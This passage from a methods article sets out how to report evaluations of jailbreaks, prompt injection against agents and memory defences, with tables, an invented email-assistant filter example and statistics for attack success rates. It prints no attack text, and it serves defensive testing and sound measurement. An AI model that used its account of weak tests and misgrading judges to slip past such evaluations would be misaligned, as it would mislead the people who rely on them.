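| AgentSentry and AttriGuard | AgentSentry's developers separated clean and attacked costs, while AttriGuard's omitted clean costs | Attacked runs alone can make overhead look small | It depends on the unit of cost |
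| Memory defences | Changed the model along with the defence | The reranker looked harmful, at −4.4 points instead of +0.6 | Partly. The reranker stayed last, but the four defences together rose from second last to joint first |
| Generation Exploitation and GCG | Compared the best of 392 responses with a single response | Generation Exploitation looked stronger | Unknown, because nobody has published an equal comparison |
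| Repeated jailbreak tests | Mixed the judge's inconsistency with the jailbreak's | Attack success rate (ASR) fell by 12 to 24 points | Not between seeds, but the test had only ten prompts |
| US hijacking tests | Separated existing attacks from new ones | Existing attacks alone made the agent look safer, at 11% instead of 81% | Unknown, because NIST gives no result for the older model under the new attacks |

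Omissions usually made a new method look better, but in the memory study an unreported change of model made a defence look harmful. So readers can't correct for missing details by assuming that every result is too favourable.

The table doesn't include every change in ranking. Lee and Kim compared two other diffusion purifiers and found that GDMP kept more accuracy than ADP under BPDA (75.59% against 66.91%) but less under the strongest attack they tried (24.06% against 33.48%). Which defence has the lower overhead can also depend on the unit of measurement. On attacked runs, Zhang and colleagues found that AgentSentry was about three seconds faster than AttriGuard but made more model calls (9.59 against 7.91).

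Changing the seed made a large difference in some experiments and almost none in others. Four AutoAttack seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.016 points on 10,000 images. DeepSec's one-step attack had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and a jailbreak test with ten prompts differed by 50 points between its best and worst seeds. Readers also can't tell from the number of replicates how much the replicates varied. In Bhowmik's corrected runs, the undefended agent got the same accuracy in all three replicates of three conversations. He describes these replicates as near copies, so readers can learn little from them about what a fresh run would give.

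### The minimum report

Eight items cover the essentials:

| Item | What to report | Why | What applies only to some systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model and attack budget | The attacker's goals, knowledge and access, the attempts per goal, the stopping rule and the effort spent on the search | A low ASR may only mean that the attack was weak | Limits on pixel changes for images, and draws per gradient for random defences |
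| 2. The four cells | Successes and totals for clean and attacked runs, with and without the defence | Readers can't separate a pooled score, or judge its precision without the totals | A comparison of jailbreaks needs plain requests with equal attempts as its baseline |
| 3. ASR rule and judge accuracy | The denominator, the rule for repeated attempts, and the judge's error rates for each system and attack | A different rule or judge can change ASR as much as a defence does | Judge checks matter most for free text, since an image already has a correct label |
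| 4. Clean performance and false positives | Tasks completed or images labelled correctly, and harmless inputs blocked | A defence that blocks everything stops every attack | False positives apply to defences that block or flag, and an adjustable threshold also needs an ROC curve |
| 5. Seeds, replicates and versions | Every seed, the spread between replicates, and dated versions of models, data and software | Others can repeat the run and see how much chance affects it | Temperature for language models, and separate noise seeds for random defences |
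| 6. Attack cost | Queries, tokens, computation, money and access | Two attacks with the same ASR may be usable by very different attackers | Gradient computation, when the attacker has the model's internals |
| 7. Defence overhead | Added time and tokens or computation, separately for clean and attacked runs | Users pay the clean overhead on nearly every run | Tokens for language models, and training time for adversarial training |
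| 8. Per-item results, code and exclusions | One row per run, the code, and every dropped item with the reason | Others can recalculate the scores and find faults | Codes in place of attack text that would be dangerous to publish |

It helps to include evidence that the attack works at all. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a new attack on a defence that others have already broken, or on a deliberately weak model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

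A report should state what each count measures as well as the total. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response the judge considered more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, that number could be from 4 to 20, for a rate per response between 0.2% and 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm.

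Judges need checking on each system because they can misgrade an unusual style of answer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often graded a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as a successful attack, which rarely happened with other models. The check also needs a large enough sample. Bhowmik checked his judge on only 24 answers, so the 95% interval for its agreement with hand grading runs from 79% to 99.9%. When ASR is low, false successes matter most. A judge that grades 1% of failed attacks as successes adds about four successes in 400 runs, which is a third of all counted successes if the reported ASR is 3%.

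A report should include clean performance even when a defence looks harmless. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on agents that learn by trial and error, such as a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. They found that some common defences did more damage than the attacks they were supposed to stop.

Exclusions are easy to overlook, and some are reasonable. Generation Exploitation found that its judge counted some responses as successes when they contained only a control marker, so it filtered them out. Other exclusions can hide how much a defence hurts performance. Suppose 308 of 400 defended tasks succeed and 12 others run out of time. If the researchers drop those 12, the success rate rises from 77.0% to 79.4%. Bhowmik fixed his rule for dropping questions before any run, which removed the temptation to choose exclusions after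 seeing the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a company adds a filter to an email assistant. Its developers run each of 400 user tasks four times. They run it clean and with a planted instruction without the filter, then repeat both runs with the filter on. The numbers are invented.

| | Clean, no filter | Clean, with filter | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
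| User tasks completed | 320 of 400 (80.0%) | 308 of 400 (77.0%) | 228 of 400 (57.0%) | 296 of 400 (74.0%) |
| Attack goals met | Not applicable | Not applicable | 160 of 400 (40.0%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |
| 95% interval for ASR | Not applicable | Not applicable | 35.3% to 44.9% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Median latency | 12 s | 16 s | 14 s | 18 s |
| 95th-percentile latency | 31 s | 45 s | 38 s | 52 s |
| Mean tokens per task, agent and filter | 5,000 | 7,000 | 6,500 | 7,500 |

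The rest of the report could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model and attack budget | The attacker can send email and knows how the filter works, but can't edit the assistant's instructions. One attempt per task. Two people spent 20 hours developing the attacks on 100 other tasks |
| ASR rule and judge | Attacked tasks in which a fixed check of the accounts finds the attacker's goal met, divided by all 400. People checked all 172 recorded successes and 200 failures, and found no errors |
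| False positives | The filter flagged 18 of 2,000 harmless tool outputs (0.9%), in 16 of the 400 clean tasks |
| Seeds, replicates and versions | One run per task in each cell. With the filter on, 50 attacked tasks had four more runs each, and the verdict varied on one. Seeds and versions are in the run log |
| Attack cost | One email per attempt, after 3,000 trial messages during development. No access to the model's internals |
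| Exclusions | None. Three runs that timed out count as failures |
| Code and results | Code and one row per run are public. The attack text is available to other testers on request |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. If *q* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

[*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

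With *q* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, this gives an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The simpler formula, *q* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), would give 1.3% to 4.7%. It is inaccurate for rates near zero, and if no attack succeeded it would give an interval of zero width.

On clean runs, the filter adds four seconds to the median but 14 seconds to the 95th percentile, so it delays the slowest tasks much more than typical ones. With the mean token counts and the pooling formula from the section on AgentDojo, the expected tokens per task at a 1% attack share are

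no filter: 0.99 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 6,500 = 5,015

with filter: 0.99 × 7,000 + 0.01 × 7,500 = 7,005

At a 20% attack share, the same calculation gives 5,300 and 7,100. The other rows can go through the formula too:

| Effect of the filter per 10,000 tasks | 1% attacked | 20% attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | 19.9 million | 18.0 million |
| Successful attacks prevented | 37 | 740 |
| Change in user tasks completed | −280 | +100 |

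At the lower share, the company loses between seven and eight completed tasks for each attack it prevents. At the higher share, the filter increases the number of completed tasks, because attacks so often disrupt the undefended assistant.

### Comparing runs of the same tasks

The filter seems to cost three points of clean performance, but the totals of 320 and 308 don't settle how strong the evidence is. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the useful information is in the tasks whose result changed. If the filter had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The same totals could come from any of these:

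| Tasks that succeeded only without the filter | Tasks that succeeded only with the filter | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 21 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 46 | 34 | 0.22 |

The first row is strong evidence of harm and the last is weak evidence. With 21 losses and nine gains, an approximate 95% interval for the loss is 0.3 to 5.7 points. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.3 in all three cases.

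Different statistical methods can give different answers on the same data. In Bhowmik's corrected runs, anomaly detection gained 4.7 points. Resampling the questions within each conversation gave a 95% interval of +0.4 to +9.1, which excludes zero. But the McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.15, and a test that treats each of the five conversations as one observation gave 0.125. The resampling weighted conversations equally, so one with 25 ordinary questions counted as much as one with 66, whereas the McNemar test weights every question equally. Bhowmik reports all three results and doesn't claim a benefit. The detector had blocked only three turns per replicate, and blocking a turn changes which memories the agent stores afterwards. Choosing the main test before seeing the results prevents a team from picking whichever test gives the answer it prefers.

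Replicates need care because runs of the same task tend to agree. Suppose the developers had run every attacked task five times and got the same result for each task every time. They would have 60 successes in 2,000 runs, and Wilson's formula would give an interval of 2.3% to 3.8%, even though the extra runs covered no new tasks.

The solution is to resample by task:

1. Draw 400 tasks at random from the original 400, allowing repeats.
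2. Keep all the runs of each task drawn, including the undefended runs if the aim is to compare the two versions.
3. Calculate the score or the difference.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Tasks can also be related to each other. Many of the pairs that Debenedetti and colleagues built for AgentDojo share a user task or an attack goal. Jailbreak prompts often come from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard approximation for this. If prompts come in families of *m* and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family, then

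effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

For 400 prompts in families of ten with a within-family correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 400/1.9, or about 211. If the families are known, researchers can resample whole families instead of single prompts.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the filter had stopped all 400 attacks. The measured ASR would be zero, but the true rate could be higher. To find a 95% upper bound, look for the rate *p* at which 400 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

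(1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

A quick approximation is 3/*n*, here 3/400. "0 of 400, 95% upper bound 0.75%" is a much better entry than "0%".

The same reasoning gives the sample size for rare failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*. Kaur calculates these sizes, along with the chance that a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, finds nothing:

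| True failure rate | Trials needed | Chance that 520 trials find no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Finding no failures on AdvBench is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.01%. Comparing two models takes more trials. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

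These figures assume that the trials are roughly independent and have the same failure rate. That assumption fails if the trials are paraphrases of one template, or if they are 100 messages from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply. Kaur counts such a series of messages as one trial. Like any interval, the bound doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

A stronger attack can make a null result informative with far fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely with the acceptable model. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials without a model failure to distinguish equally well between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A high ASR alone doesn't make an attack a good test, however. If the campaign succeeded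 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed campaign would not help tell them apart.

This argument is convincing, but the two probabilities are hard to measure. Measuring the 90% requires a positive control, a model that testers already know to be vulnerable. Measuring the 10% requires a model they already know to be acceptable, which is harder to find. For a defence such as the email filter, the undefended assistant is a natural positive control. The attacks worked on it in 160 of 400 tasks, so if the same attacks failed in all 400 with the filter on, that would be strong evidence that the filter stops them.

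### A seed record

A single seed at the top of a program lets others repeat the whole experiment in order, but they may have to rerun everything to reach the one run they want to inspect. Mohan and colleagues avoid this in RoAd-RL by calculating a seed for each episode, which is one complete attempt at a task:

episode seed = (experiment seed × 10,007 + episode number) mod 2³¹

"Mod 2³¹" means the remainder after dividing by 2³¹, which keeps the number small enough for common software. With experiment seed 7, the seed for episode 212 is 7 × 10,007 + 212 = 70,261. With this seed, anyone can rerun that episode alone, and a clean and an attacked episode can start from the same conditions.

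If episodes are numbered from zero, this rule gives episode 10,007 under seed 0 the same seed as episode 0 under seed 1, so an experiment shouldn't have more than 10,007 episodes per seed. RoAd-RL also passes a seed to both the attack and the defence at each step. If both use it to start the same kind of random number generator, their noise could match, which would be unrealistic for a random defence. A researcher can prevent this by deriving a separate seed for each.

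For the email assistant, the log entry for one run might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Task 212, attacked, with filter, replicate 1 |
| Experiment seed and run seed | 7 and 70,261 (replicate 2 uses experiment seed 8) |
| Agent | Provider, dated model version, region, temperature 0.7, run seed sent |
| Filter | Dated model version, temperature 0 |
| Judge | Account check, version 1.3, no randomness |
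| Software | Benchmark version, library versions and name of the random number generator |
| Time | Start and finish, with any wait for rate limits |
| Text | The complete input and output of every model call |
| Result | User task completed, attack goal not met |

A hosted model may not reproduce an answer from the same run seed (see the section on repeated jailbreak tests), in which case the saved text is the only reliable record of the answer. A report on an image experiment can omit the temperature and text fields, but it needs to identify the images and the exact trained model.

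### A shorter report for small teams

A complete report can be a heavy burden for a student or a small company. Much of it takes only writing, though. Stating the threat model, the ASR rule, the model versions and the exclusions needs no extra runs, and most software already logs times and tokens. The expensive parts are more tasks, more replicates and stronger attacks. A reasonable minimum is:

- a short threat model, with the number of attempts
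- the four cells on one random sample of tasks, chosen before the first run
- the ASR rule, with 50 verdicts checked by hand
- model versions, settings, seeds and dates
- mean time and tokens for the clean and attacked cells
- a spreadsheet with one row per run

The team can leave out latency percentiles. It can usually leave out replicates too, unless the defence is random or the claim concerns repeated attempts. If money is still short, it should test on fewer tasks before it drops the undefended baseline or weakens the attack, since error bars don't reveal a weak attack.

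With 100 tasks instead of 400, a fall in successful attacks from 40 to 3 would still be convincing, because the interval for the defended ASR would be 1.0% to 8.5%. The smaller sample would weaken the clean comparison more. If five tasks succeeded only without the filter and two only with it, the result would be compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. The team should then say that it couldn't detect a small loss, as Bhowmik does with his own results. He also took his conversations in the order of their release so he couldn't pick favourable ones.

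### Mechanical compliance

Researchers may fill in any template without thinking, as Carlini and colleagues warned about their own checklist in 2019. Longer forms probably make this worse. Kaur's template for reporting a null result has 22 fields, which Kaur says laboratories can fill in with data they already have. This seems too optimistic, since the fields include success rates against known safe and unsafe models, and results on new families of attacks. A laboratory that hasn't run those tests might guess. Templates should accept "not measured" as an entry, and also "doesn't apply" with a reason.

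The template would have revealed some of DeepSec's problems but not all of them. Readers would have seen from the four cells that DeepSec relied on images made against an undefended classifier, and from the counts that they shouldn't compare results on 134 images with results on 1,000. But the team could have filled in every line correctly while its attack programs were still faulty. Carlini found the faults by running DeepSec's published code and comparing it with other versions. For one attack, DeepSec reported a 76% success rate, while the official program reached 95%.

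For this reason, the per-item results and code are probably the most valuable items in the template, and a reviewer should use them, not just check that they exist. Rerunning 20 random rows would reveal many mistakes in the record. Trying a new attack would test whether the defence withstands an attack that the report doesn't cover, which a completed template can't show.
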